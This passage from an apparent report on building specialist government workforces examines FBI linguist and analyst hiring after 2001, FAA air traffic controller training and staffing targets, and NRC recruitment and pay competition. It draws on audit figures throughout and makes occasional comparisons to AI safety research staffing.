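After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American intelligence agencies needed people who already spoke languages such as Arabic and Pashto and whom the government would trust with secrets. They couldn't rely on briefly trained beginners, as contact tracing services could. The best public record of their expansion concerns the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates federal crimes and gathers intelligence inside the United States. The inspector general of the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, audited the bureau's hiring and translation several times.

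The FBI wanted more linguists, who listen to intercepted calls and translate documents, and more intelligence analysts, who combine information from many sources to assess threats.

### Linguists hired and lost

The FBI had 883 linguists on the day of the attacks and 1,214 by April 2004, according to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The FBI hired 626 linguists to grow by 331, so nearly one left for every two it hired. The number of Arabic linguists rose from 70 to 216, and the number of linguists in Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages, from one to eight.

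The table covers the languages for which the FBI had set hiring goals. The figures come from the inspector general's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). Fiscal years begin the previous October.

| Fiscal year | Hiring goal | Hired | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 297 to 352 | 254 | 191 |
| 2003 | 263 | 164 | 98 |
| 2004 | 332 | 205 | 117 |
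| 2005 (first half) | 264 for the calendar year | 147 | 70 |

The FBI told the auditors that it had added linguists as fast as its earmarked funding allowed. That is hard to reconcile with the missed goals, because the FBI set them only after it had the money. It also had "target staffing levels", which estimated how many linguists the workload required regardless of funding. Unlike ISC2's workforce gap, which mixed funded and unfunded posts, the FBI's figures separated the two. In March 2005 the FBI met its target levels in 23 of 52 languages.

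Demand was rising too, as in a dynamic shortage. The FBI assumed that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. By that standard, it needed about 198 linguists in fiscal 2001 and 313 in fiscal 2003 to review the material it collected in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Urdu. It had 104 linguists in those languages when the attacks happened and 310 in April 2004. The 2004 total nearly matched the number needed in fiscal 2003, but many of the 310 worked part-time, and linguists also had to help with interviews, searches and trials.

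### Languages, tests and clearances

On September 17, 2001, the FBI's director appealed for speakers of Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Mandarin, and more than 20,000 people applied within 30 days. But those applications were for all languages, not just these four, and the FBI was competing with other intelligence agencies and private firms for the same few speakers. By March 2005, it had met its hiring goals for the year in only 14 of 43 languages.

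Applicants then took language tests. Linguists need to know the culture as well as the language, because people who suspect a wiretap may speak in code or allusions. From fiscal 2002 to 2004, the FBI selected 9,878 applicants for contract work, and 3,305 failed the tests. Another 674 failed a lie detector test, seemed unsuitable, or did not get security approval. The FBI hired 748. Most of the others had probably withdrawn or were still waiting, since the Office of the Inspector General lists no outcome for them. These totals are approximate because the FBI's hiring tables don't all agree.

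Security checks rejected far fewer people than the language tests, but they could take much longer. Each linguist needed a Top Secret clearance, which required an interview, a polygraph and a background investigation. Native speakers were often the hardest to clear. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Statement for the Record* (2010), many linguists had extensive foreign connections, which made their background checks complex. The Partnership for Public Service (2010), a nonprofit that studies the federal government, reported that applicants to the Central Intelligence Agency could fail because they had relatives in a country with significant terrorist activity or had recently visited Iran. Someone who learned Pashto from grandparents in Kandahar might pass the language test easily and then wait more than a year for a clearance.

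The FBI had some reason for caution. It re-examined contract linguists in higher-risk positions and suspended 12 of the first 193 it finished reviewing because their polygraph results were deceptive or inconclusive. It later reinstated two. The figures don't show how many of the other ten were actual risks, or how many loyal applicants the original checks had excluded.

Before fiscal 2002, the FBI took about two years to hire a contract linguist. By early 2004 it had cut this to 13 months. A year later it reported 14 months, but the inspector general counted 16 because the FBI had left out time between the main stages. The average for fiscal 2005 to 2008 was about 19 months, according to Inspector General Fine (2010) in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation*.

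A firm that the FBI hired to study its application process found that applications spent over 70% of the time in queues, though the firm didn't study the final security decision, one of the slowest steps. When the FBI badly needed speakers of a particular language, it flew applicants in for tests, set strict deadlines for its offices and processed the applications in an average of 31 days. Managers said this had not weakened the checks, but the FBI had to stop everything else to do it, so it couldn't process every applicant this way.

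### How large was the translation backlog?

The FBI defined its backlog as any material nobody had reviewed. Auditors published several estimates of the backlog of counterterrorism recordings, including more than one for the same period.

| Audit | What the estimate covers | Hours unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Recordings in counterterrorism languages, October 2001 to December 2003 | 123,638 |
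| 2005 | Recordings from counterterrorism cases, October 2001 to December 2003 | 24,786 |
| 2005 | Recordings from counterterrorism cases, October 2001 to March 2005 | 38,514 |
| 2005 | Field offices' own estimates after corrections, March 2005 | 8,354 |
| 2009 | Raw FBI data, September 2008 | about 47,000 |
| 2009 | One FBI system after corrections, September 2008 | 4,770 |

The first estimate is five times the second because the auditors changed their method. In 2004 they used a quarterly survey that recorded material by language, so an Arabic recording counted as counterterrorism even if it came from a counterintelligence case, which concerns foreign spies. In 2005 they used a monthly survey of counterterrorism cases, and subtracted its totals from those of the quarterly survey to estimate the rest.

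For both surveys, field offices gathered the figures by hand from several sources. Supervisors in busy offices needed about a week to complete the quarterly survey. The computer systems also caused errors. When storage filled up, the systems could delete unreviewed recordings, and the archived copies did not show whether a linguist had listened to them.

The FBI argued that the raw totals included many recordings that needed no further work. For example, if a linguist at headquarters reviewed a ten-hour recording from the New York office, but New York's system still listed it as unreviewed, the national backlog would be ten hours too high. The FBI also excluded recordings that came from closed cases, were made after a court order had expired, or were only in English. Fine accepted some of these corrections but pointed out that nobody had verified them and that they covered only one system.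 He thought the true figure for 2008 was probably between 4,770 and 47,000 hours.

By the FBI's planning standard, clearing the smaller backlog within a year would take five linguists, and clearing the larger one would take 47. The two sides also disagreed about whether the backlog was growing. The raw data showed that it had increased more than fivefold since fiscal 2003, but the FBI claimed a 40% reduction.

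Most of the unreviewed audio, 669,228 hours by March 2005, came from counterintelligence. The FBI had never intended to translate all of it, because some was noise and some was kept in case later evidence made it relevant. This policy was reasonable, but the FBI couldn't show how much of the backlog fell into those categories, so the total is a poor guide to how many linguists it should have hired.

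None of the FBI's counterterrorism backlog in March 2005 was in the highest-priority cases, as the bureau emphasized in its *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005), but 72% was in the next level down. Three years later, two of the highest-priority investigations had 740 hours of unreviewed audio in English, according to Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*. Because that audio was in English, hiring more linguists would not have solved that part of the problem.

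### Contractors, shared work and incentives

Almost all the growth in linguists came from contractors. Between September 2001 and March 2005, the number of contract linguists rose from 492 to 931, while the number on permanent staff rose only from 391 to 407. Contractors did much the same work and needed the same clearance. But they could decline work, and those on counterterrorism and counterintelligence averaged about 29 hours a week. If all 931 worked those hours, they supplied about as much labor as 680 full-time staff.

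The budget for the FBI's language program, which paid its contractors, was also unstable. It rose from $21.5 million in fiscal 2001 to $66.1 million in 2004, helped by a large special appropriation, then fell to $36.2 million in 2005. By September 2008, the total number of linguists had fallen from 1,338 to 1,298. Slow hiring could also explain that decline, since the FBI met its 2008 hiring targets in only two of 14 critical languages.

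Sharing linguists between offices was a form of reallocation. In November 2001 the FBI opened a translation center at headquarters to assign work to linguists around the country over a secure network, so an office with no Urdu speaker no longer had to hire one. But FBI policy required intercepted al-Qaeda recordings to be reviewed within 12 hours, and in April 2004, 36% of those that offices forwarded to the center took longer than that to arrive. The FBI also ran and staffed a National Virtual Translation Center for all the intelligence agencies, but the FBI's audits don't measure what that center achieved.

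Reducing linguists' workload may have been as useful as hiring more of them. English speakers took over recordings that needed no translation. In the Washington field office, contractors removed certain unintelligible calls, which spared linguists more than 1,800 hours of audio in one month. At that rate, the office would save as much work in a year as about 22 linguists do. The inspector general recommended that other offices adopt the technique.

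There is less evidence for language scholarships and bonuses, because the audits' hiring tables don't show how many linguists either one brought in or kept. Scholarships can add to the supply of speakers, but a student who is new to Arabic needs years of study and then a security clearance. Bonuses work sooner, but hiring a linguist away from another intelligence agency doesn't increase the total number in government.

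### When many analysts are new

The FBI had 1,023 intelligence analysts before the attacks and 2,161 in June 2006, according to the FBI. It hired 864 analysts in the last 21 months of that period, so up to 40% of its analysts in June 2006 were recent recruits.

Early progress was slower. From October 2001 to July 2004 the FBI hired 540 analysts and lost 291, some of them to other FBI jobs. In fiscal 2004 it met 39% of its goal of 787 hires and ended the year with 32% of its analyst posts vacant, according to the inspector general's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train, and Retain Intelligence Analysts* (2005). The FBI had based that goal on the number of new posts in the budget, without estimating how many analysts it needed, how many would leave, or how many new ones it could train.

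The FBI's training for analysts was weak. Its five-week basic course was supposedly compulsory, but classes were only 56% full. More than 60% of the analysts who took it said it had not met their expectations, mostly because it didn't cover their daily work or the databases they used. Most instructors came from other agencies or contractors, while students wanted to learn how the FBI itself approached problems. The FBI replaced the course with a seven-week one in September 2004.

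Some new analysts also found that their offices had little idea how to use them. Analysts escorted visitors, answered phones and collected secret waste paper for burning. They reported spending 31% of their time on administrative work and said a third of that was unrelated to their jobs. The FBI's head of intelligence replied that agents did these chores too, which suggested a shortage of assistants. But 27% of analysts said agents rarely or never understood what analysts could do, and hiring more analysts may achieve little in offices where that is true.

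Most FBI analysts were generally satisfied with their assignments, but those who had joined within three years, held advanced degrees or had worked in intelligence before were less satisfied. The FBI had tried hardest to recruit these people. Until Congress changed the law in December 2004, federal pay rules also kept analysts out of the top regular pay grade unless they became supervisors. However, turnover may already have been improving. Government Executive's *FBI falls short in hiring, retaining intelligence analysts* (2005) reports that it had fallen for two years in a row.

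The number of FBI analysts grew faster than the bureau's ability to plan for them. By April 2007, the FBI had carried out only five of the 15 recommendations from 2005 and still had no hiring goals based on how many analysts it needed and expected to lose, according to the inspector general's *Follow-up Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2007).

### Quality and secrecy

Analysts who joined between 2002 and 2004 were much more likely than their predecessors to have an advanced degree, and many had experience in military intelligence or had lived abroad. But 39% of analysts in field offices had not worked on any intelligence report for wider distribution in the three months before the auditors surveyed them. Qualifications alone are therefore a poor measure of an expansion, although these analysts had other duties and were not necessarily idle.

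The FBI checked linguists' work more directly. From January 2003, it required supervisors to have all of a new linguist's translations reviewed for three months, followed by quarterly checks for the rest of the first year. None of the four offices the auditors visited fully complied, because the reviewers had to be linguists, who already had too much to translate. Like the AI safety organizations in the MATS Research interviews, the FBI had no spare capacity for supervision.

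By April 2004, the same four offices had reviewed 151 linguists with more than a year's service, and 17 of them (11%) had unsatisfactory results. There is no comparable figure from before the expansion, so whether quality had fallen is unknown. By 2009 the FBI had a separate quality control unit, but it still didn't ensure that linguists who failed a review were reviewed again.

Outsiders can't judge how much harm came from leaving recordings unreviewed, and successes are just as hard to count. Savage (2009) noted in *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says* that the 2009 audit gave no example of a delayed translation that had kept the FBI from finding a terrorist. That is only weak reassurance, because any such example might be secret, and the FBI can't know what is in recordings it hasn't played.

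Secrecy also makes it hard to tell where the shortages were worst. The FBI classified the full 2004 audit, and the public summary omits the backlog for each language. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General investigated allegations by Sibel Edmonds, a former FBI contract linguist, and acknowledged in its public summary that the missing material makes parts of the summary hard to understand.

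Even less is public about the other agencies. GAO's testimony to Congress, *Foreign Languages*, omits detailed staffing figures for the FBI and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Those figures are in a separate classified report. It is therefore unclear whether the FBI had more trouble than other agencies or whether more of its trouble was published.

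## Why does hiring more air traffic controllers take years to help?

New air traffic controllers take years to qualify, and many leave before they do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has increased its hiring every year since 2021. It still had about 6% fewer controllers at the end of fiscal 2025 than ten years earlier, although flights increased by about 10% between 2015 and 2024, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025).

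Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Some watch the runways from airport towers, while others use radar to direct flights near airports or at cruising altitude. Training is slow even though the work is operational, in the sense that an examiner can check whether a trainee does it correctly.

### From application to certification

Someone with no experience goes through five stages.

1. *Application.* Applicants must be US citizens aged 30 or under. The FAA receives about 18,500 applications each time it advertises.
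2. *Aptitude test.* The test covers abilities such as memory, planning and spatial reasoning. People who score well receive a tentative offer.
3. *Medical and security checks.* These include a physical examination, a drug test, a psychological questionnaire and a background investigation.
4. *The FAA Academy in Oklahoma City.* Trainees spend four to six months learning the rules and practicing on simulated traffic.
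5. *Training at a facility.* Trainees learn the local airspace, then handle real traffic under supervision. They qualify for one position at a time and become fully certified once they can work every position there.

The whole process takes two to six years. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) estimates an average of at least 4.8 years from tentative offer to certification at the centers that handle high-altitude flights. The average is 5.5 years at the largest airport facilities, because most of their controllers have to qualify at a smaller one first.

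Only about 4% of inexperienced applicants between fiscal 2017 and 2022 started at the FAA's academy. Most got no further than the aptitude test. About 62% of those invited never took it, and the FAA rejected 32% of test takers because of their scores.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received a tentative offer | 9,107 | |
| Accepted it | 8,442 | 665 |
| Passed the medical and security checks | 4,619 | 3,823 |
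| Started at the academy | 3,964 | 655 |
| Graduated from the academy | 2,610 | 1,354 |
| Certified or still in training by 2024 | 2,258 | 352 |

Of those who started at the academy, 43% were no longer controllers or trainees by 2024. The final figure will be higher because some of the remaining 2,258 had not finished training. The counts are approximate because GAO had to match records from three databases.

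### Losses unrelated to aptitude

After the job offer, the hiring process lost the most applicants during the medical and security checks. Some had a disqualifying condition, but others probably gave up waiting. Applicants whose questionnaire answers raise concerns need a further psychological evaluation, which in recent years has taken more than two years on average. Many applicants who don't need one get medical clearance within a month or two.

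About 14% of the people who passed every check and received a final offer declined it. FAA officials told GAO that some had found other jobs in the meantime or could no longer move at short notice. Academy students described hearing nothing from the FAA for long periods, then being asked to provide detailed medical histories within days.

Better administration can reduce these delays. In August 2024, about 1,200 of the 2,600 candidates in the hiring process were waiting for a further psychological evaluation. The FAA then raised the fees it paid evaluators, added staff and simplified its reviews. By June 2025, about 1,000 were waiting, although the number of candidates had grown to 4,600. The FAA has also cut more than four months from the hiring process in some cases, but that is a small part of the six years it can take to become a controller.

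### Why a shortage slows its own cure

A trainee handling real traffic needs an experienced controller alongside, so one position takes two people. Suppose a tower has 12 certified controllers and needs 10 to cover its schedule. The other two can each teach one trainee at a time. If training takes a year and everyone passes, the tower gains two controllers a year. But if two of the 12 retire before training starts, the remaining 10 have no time to teach, and the tower gains nobody, however many graduates the academy sends.

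Managers can assign trainees to positions the trainees have already mastered, but the FAA acknowledges in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* that regularly relying on them delays their full certification. Managers can also ask for overtime, which rose from 1.7% of controllers' hours in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025. The FAA warns that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout and eventually drives people to leave, which would worsen the shortage.

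The academy needs experienced controllers too. Niles reports in *FAA Says It Met 2,000-Controller Hiring Target* that most of its instructors are retired controllers and that many have worked double shifts. Working controllers must oversee some parts of the course, but short-staffed facilities are reluctant to release them. In 2025 the National Academies reported that the FAA was confident it had solved the instructor shortage, but the Transportation Department's inspector general still listed it among the academy's problems in February 2026, according to Reuters' *US watchdog to review high failure rate in FAA air traffic control*. A lack of research mentors may limit AI safety in a similar way.

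Moving certified controllers between facilities is faster than training beginners, but it also takes up instructors' time. A controller who moves has to learn the new facility's airspace and certify again, which typically takes about 18 months. In April 2026, about 1,000 previously certified controllers were retraining after a move.

The FAA could still make better use of transfers. About 30% of its facilities are more than 10% below their staffing targets, and another 30% are more than 10% above. Yet of the 218 controllers a year who voluntarily left overstaffed facilities, only about 45 went to understaffed ones. Ordering controllers to move also causes problems. *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that an audit faulted the FAA for lacking a comprehensive staffing strategy when it relocated 12 controllers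 from Long Island to Philadelphia in 2024.

Controllers who trained elsewhere, mainly in the military, can skip the academy. But their share of new trainees fell from 37% in fiscal 2019 to 20% in 2023. The FAA says fewer controllers are leaving military posts.

### Hiring 2,028 people to gain 568

In fiscal 2025 the FAA hired 2,028 trainees, the most since 2008. It lost 1,460 people, including trainees who failed and controllers who retired, resigned or took other jobs. The net gain was 568, or about one extra person for every 3.6 hired, and it was mostly people who couldn't yet work unsupervised.

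Hiring more people also increases losses, because about a third of new trainees leave while at the academy. The FAA expected 1,711 losses in fiscal 2026, of which 951 were trainees leaving the academy or failing at a facility and only 215 were retirements. The table shows the 2025 results and the forecasts that followed.

| Fiscal year | Hires | Losses | Certified controllers at year end | In training at year end |
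|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 2,028 | 1,460 | 10,694 | 4,138 |
| 2026 | 2,200 | 1,711 | 10,968 | 4,352 |
| 2027 | 2,300 | 1,753 | 11,134 | 4,732 |
| 2028 | 2,400 | 1,843 | 11,312 | 5,112 |

The FAA planned to hire 6,900 people over three years but expected to have only 618 more certified controllers at the end. Many of the recruits would still be in training by then, so the forecast understates what the hiring will eventually achieve. But it shows that even record hiring can add few certified controllers within three years.

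### Interruptions that last for decades

In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed thousands of striking controllers. The FAA hired replacements over the next few years, so a large share of the workforce had started at about the same time. Controllers can retire on a full pension after 25 years and usually must leave at 56. Retirements among controllers hired in the early 1980s peaked in 2007, when those hired in 1982 completed 25 years. The FAA then had to hire large numbers again. Today's recruits could produce another wave around 2050.

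Shorter interruptions also have lasting effects:

- In 2013, automatic federal budget cuts led to a hiring freeze. The FAA hired about 1,200 fewer controllers than planned between fiscal 2013 and 2015, by GAO's count.
- A 35-day government shutdown stopped all hiring and training in the winter of 2018–19. The FAA missed that year's hiring target by about 400.
- The pandemic closed the academy for four months in 2020. The FAA hired about 500 people in fiscal 2021 instead of 910, and many facilities slowed or stopped training to keep staff apart.

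People hired in 2021 would have become certified between about 2023 and 2026, so the pandemic gap reduced the number of experienced controllers just as traffic recovered. The FAA can't fill such a gap quickly by doubling the next class, because it has too few instructors.

These interruptions explain only part of the shortage. From 2013 to 2023, the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its own staffing model called for. The National Academies mostly blamed outside constraints, but noted that until 2023 the FAA's plans showed no intention of reversing its staffing losses.

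Although the FAA kept the academy open during the 43-day shutdown in the fall of 2025, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told senators that perhaps 400 to 500 trainees had given up. His figure was rough, but the plan also reports trainee losses and declined job offers. Trainees may leave because they doubt they will have a job, even if their classes continue.

### How the FAA lowered its target

In May 2026 the FAA cut its staffing target from 14,633 to 12,563 controllers, mostly by lowering the availability factor it uses to calculate the target from 2.14 to 1.87. This factor allows for the time controllers spend on leave, in training or on other duties away from traffic.

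Suppose the FAA must staff a post seven days a week and each controller works five. The factor is then 7/5 = 1.4 controllers, before allowing for time away from the post. It rises to 1.4 / 0.75 = 1.87 if leave, training and other duties take a quarter of working time, and to 1.4 / 0.65 = 2.15, close to the old factor, if they take 35%.

With everything else unchanged, the old factor would give a target of about 14,380 (12,563 × 2.14 / 1.87), so the new factor accounts for about 1,800 of the 2,070 controllers the FAA removed from its target. The FAA's shortfall depends heavily on an assumption about controllers' time, while the cybersecurity gap rested on survey answers.

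The FAA based the change on the National Academies' review, which Congress had ordered. The review compared two staffing models. The FAA's traditional model estimates how much work the forecast traffic will create. The FAA developed the other model with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. That model starts by asking facility managers how many people they need. The reviewers thought the joint model probably overstated the time needed for other duties, and they preferred the traditional one.

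But the reviewers also warned that the traditional model might allow too little time for training and other duties, and that its estimates of how long tasks take were at least a decade old. They couldn't test the accuracy of either model. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt the old target, but it is weaker evidence for the new one.

The FAA also argues that controllers spend too little of their shifts directing traffic. The average fell from 4.68 hours per eight-hour shift in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. If the 10,694 certified controllers returned to the 2008 average, they would do as much work as about 12,480 do now, nearly the new target. But extra hours at a quiet tower don't help a busy one, and some idle time is unavoidable when traffic comes in peaks. The National Academies called the decline "perplexing" and recommended that the FAA find out what caused it.

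The union says it had no part in the new plan, and it blames the current shortage on a similar plan from 12 years ago, according to AvBrief's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue*. That explanation is hard to defend because the FAA never hired as many people as its traditional model required. A more practical objection is that the savings depend on scheduling software the FAA doesn't yet use. Michael McCormick, a professor who helped develop the joint model, says schedule changes also require bargaining with the union. In Tuquero (2026), *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*, he says the FAA must hire over 2,000 people a year for at least three years under either model.

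It is also unclear whether the target includes trainees. The FAA calls 12,563 the "total staffing target" in its plan, but its announcement described that number as a target for fully certified controllers (FAA, 2026). In September 2025, FAA facilities had 14,223 controllers including trainees, which is above the target, but only 10,693 were certified, 1,870 below it. The FAA plans to adopt a measure that counts each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller. That would be more informative than either total if the fractions reflect how much work trainees do.

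### College courses, pay and bonuses

Some colleges teach air traffic control under an FAA program. Of the college-trained applicants who received offers between 2017 and 2022, 41% were certified or still in training by the end of GAO's study, compared with 22% of other applicants. Much of the difference arose before training began. The FAA lost 27% of the college group and 49% of the others during medical and security checks, perhaps because students who had already chosen the career were more willing to wait. It then lost 24% and 37% at the academy, but the losses were similar, at 15% and 13%, at the facilities where trainees handle real traffic.

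College training therefore seems to help people reach a facility, but there is no sign that it improves their chances after they arrive. An enhanced version of the program lets graduates skip the academy, which would free places there for others. By the end of fiscal 2025 the FAA had approved 11 enhanced programs at ten schools, though it expected few recruits from them at first.

The FAA once turned away many college-trained candidates. In 2014 it began requiring applicants to pass a questionnaire about their background before taking the aptitude test. According to AVweb's *FAA Reaches $68.8 Million Settlement in DEI-Related Hiring Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs in a racial discrimination case alleged that fewer than 14% of about 4,000 college-trained applicants passed. The FAA denied wrongdoing and said the old aptitude test screened out too few people. It had dropped the questionnaire by 2018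 and has since agreed to settle the case.

In 2025 the FAA raised academy students' starting salaries by nearly 30% and added a payment for completing the course. Higher pay may persuade more people to accept offers and to stay, but the FAA wasn't short of applicants. It received 12,350 applications in one 24-hour period, according to the industry association ATCA. FAA forecasts also suggest that higher pay will do little to raise completion rates. The agency expects to lose 34% of new hires at the academy in fiscal 2026 and 32% in 2028, compared with 34% of those who started in the earlier period.

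Retention bonuses help sooner than hiring because the people who receive them are already certified and can teach. Controllers who are eligible to retire can get 20% of their basic pay for each extra year they work. In fiscal 2025 almost 400 controllers and supervisors took the bonus, which cost about $12.3 million, or roughly $31,000 each. The FAA says the bonus retained nearly all of them, but many would have stayed anyway, since only 24% of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility. If 24% of the 400 would otherwise have left, the bonus kept at most 96 people, at about $128,000 each. That may still be worthwhile when a replacement takes years to train. But retirements in fiscal 2025 were slightly higher than the FAA had projected, which suggests the effect was modest.

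### Results since the 2026 plan

The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, slightly more than its target of 2,200 (Ryan, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*, 2026). The number of certified controllers has grown much more slowly. 123ATC's unofficial *Air Traffic Controller Staffing Dashboard* (2026) counted 10,731 in November 2026, only 83 more than a year earlier, while the number of trainees had grown by 670. If those figures are right, the FAA is well behind its forecast of 274 more certified controllers in fiscal 2026.

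Scheduling may change sooner. In October the FAA and the union agreed on a 2.8% raise, backdated to January. Congress had made the raise conditional on controllers working more efficiently. Two senators had objected to linking it to how much time controllers spend on traffic. Under the deal, facilities will track controllers' time, local managers and union representatives will write scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic, and transfers to the most understaffed facilities will get priority, according to AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*. These changes address the problems the National Academies identified, but they are too recent to have shown results. When the deal was announced, many controllers were still working mandatory overtime and six-day weeks, according to *US air traffic controllers to get 2.8% pay raise under FAA deal* (Shepardson and Oladipo,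 2026).

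## How can public agencies keep specialists whom industry pays more?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, competes for staff with the companies it regulates. Its engineers can leave to work for a power company or a reactor designer, whereas air traffic controllers have few other employers to choose from. The NRC has also had to plan for a nuclear boom twice, in the 2000s and now.

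### Staffing for a forecast

In 2006 the NRC expected at least 20 applications to build 29 reactors, with the first arriving in October 2007. No one had applied for a construction license since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The share of NRC staff eligible to retire was also due to rise from 16% to 33% by 2010. According to GAO's *Human Capital* (2007), the NRC planned to grow from about 3,100 employees to nearly 4,000 by 2010, which meant hiring 300 to 400 people a year.

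The forecast determined much of that growth. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount*, an article on Workforce.com, puts the review of one plant at 100,000 hours of work over 30 months. If a reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on applications, 20 reviews take 1,250 person-years. Finishing them in 30 months would take 500 people, which matches the NRC's estimate that it needed at least 500 new skilled posts by fiscal 2009. If the NRC hired 500 people and only five reviews went ahead, it would need 125 of them and would have to find other work for the remaining 375.

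The NRC had received 17 applications by the time the article appeared, but an application doesn't oblige a company to build anything. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), it was clear by 2011 that the boom would not happen, partly because natural gas was cheap and people worried about the safety of nuclear plants.

The table combines figures from GAO and the NRC. Full-time equivalents and employees are different measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

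| Date | NRC staff | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2005 | about 3,100 | Full-time equivalents |
| Fiscal 2010 | almost 4,000 | Full-time equivalents |
| Fiscal 2018 | about 3,190 | Full-time equivalents in the budget |
| January 2022 | 2,686 | Employees |
| January 2025 | 2,885 | Employees |
| Fiscal 2026 | 2,802 | Full-time equivalents in the budget |
| Fiscal 2027 | 2,606 | Full-time equivalents requested |

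Hiring early was reasonable because most recruits needed from one to several years of training, and the first applications for new reactors were less than two years away. About half of the 371 people who joined the NRC in fiscal 2006 replaced staff who had left, so the agency would have needed them anyway. Its managers also judged that reviewing new reactors took mostly the same skills as overseeing existing ones, which made it easier to move people if the forecast was wrong.

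The NRC was slower to respond when the boom failed. It didn't start planning a smaller workforce until June 2014, three years after the outcome was clear. GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) found that the NRC had cut 587 full-time equivalents since its 2011 peak but had no staffing goals beyond its two-year budget cycle. That cycle was short for an agency that expected to spend 42 months on an application, including hearings. GAO recommended longer-term goals and suggested they could be ranges, which would have let the NRC hire for the low end and prepare for the high end. The NRC now forecasts its workload five years ahead.

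By January 2022 the NRC's workforce was about a third below its peak and smaller than before the expansion. An agency that shrinks by hiring fewer people also tends to age. FEDweek, summarizing an audit by the NRC's inspector general, reported that a third of employees were eligible to retire, double the federal average. The NRC was again preparing for more applications, and many of its most experienced people could leave at any time.

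### How industry fees pay for the staff

Companies that hold or apply for licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pay most of the agency's costs. The law long required the NRC to recover about 90% of its budget through fees, and it now recovers nearly all of its budget except the cost of certain excluded activities. In the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, fees cover $756 million of the $892 million requested, or 85%.

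Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, even though the agency charges fees. In early 2007, a temporary budget law held its funding at the 2006 level, $95 million less than the House and a Senate committee had approved. The NRC warned that it might stop nearly all new hiring that year, while it was expanding.

Fees also give existing companies a reason to object to staff they don't need. Suppose a regulator costs $900 million a year and splits that equally among 100 operating reactors and 20 applicants. Each pays $7.5 million. If the applicants withdraw and the regulator keeps its staff, each operating reactor pays $9 million, and the extra $1.5 million goes to staff who are no longer needed. Real NRC fees are more complicated, but the NRC's budget fell only about 6% between 2010 and 2016. Companies complained to GAO that they couldn't tell how the NRC planned to spend the money.

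Congress has since excluded more of the NRC's work on advanced reactors from the fees, so taxpayers fund it. This spares today's operators the cost of the NRC's preparations for their future competitors. It also lets the NRC build expertise before there are enough applicants to pay for it, although funding for that expertise then depends on yearly votes in Congress.

### What a pay gap includes

Salary comparisons can be misleading even when two jobs involve the same work and require the same experience. Private employers may also pay in company shares, and public employers often offer better pensions and a lower risk of layoffs.

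Suppose an engineer can choose between the two jobs below. The company lays off 10% of its engineers each year and the agency 2%, and a layoff costs an engineer half a year's salary.

| Yearly value | Agency | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $150,000 | $190,000 |
| Shares | $0 | $40,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Average loss from layoffs | −$1,500 | −$9,500 |
| Total | $178,500 | $230,500 |

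The salary gap is $40,000, but the full gap is $52,000. The full gap falls to $12,000 if the shares are worthless. Two engineers could therefore reasonably make opposite choices if one expects the company to fail and the other expects it to triple in value.

A pension helps an agency keep people until they qualify for it, but then makes leaving more attractive. If the same engineer can retire on $60,000 a year, staying pays $150,000, while retiring and joining the company pays $250,000, made up of a $190,000 salary and the pension. The pension therefore widens the gap in yearly income from $40,000 to $100,000, although staying longer usually means a larger pension later.

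### What the NRC offered recruits

The NRC's experience in 2006 suggests that an agency doesn't always have to match industry pay. It hired 371 people that year, and 54% of them came in at midlevel, many with experience in the nuclear industry. Midlevel recruits generally needed less training than graduates. The agency paid recruitment incentives totaling $979,000 to more than 140 people, up from six people in fiscal 2004.

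That is about $7,000 each, which would cover less than two months of the gap in the example. Yet at least 90% of the roughly 60 midlevel recruits who received an incentive had worked in the private sector. Either the gap for these jobs was small or the recruits valued something else about the NRC. An analysis of a 2004 survey of federal employees ranked it the third-best federal organization to work for. More than 90% of its recruits stayed at least three years, and only about 6% of its staff left each year.

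However, GAO pointed out that the NRC had not tested whether the incentives changed anyone's decision. Competition was also still mild, and managers expected more trouble once companies started hiring for new reactors. GAO later recommended that the NRC do more to ensure it could hire and keep enough staff to license advanced reactors. In April 2025, 18 years after GAO first raised the problem, the NRC was still working out how to measure its recruitment and retention.

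The NRC also had trouble absorbing its recruits. Its headquarters was so full that some couldn't sit with their teams, which made them harder to supervise, and training classes started six months late for lack of rooms. The agency closed about 55 gaps in critical skills during fiscal 2006 but identified 115 new ones. One manager thought it spent too much effort recruiting beginners, who applied in large numbers, and too little recruiting experienced people.

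### Paying people to stay or to pass on what they know

An agency can raise pay for a whole profession or offer bonuses to selected people. American banking regulators have set their own pay scales outside the ordinary civil service grades since 1989, and the Department of Homeland Security has had a separate pay system for cybersecurity staff since 2021.

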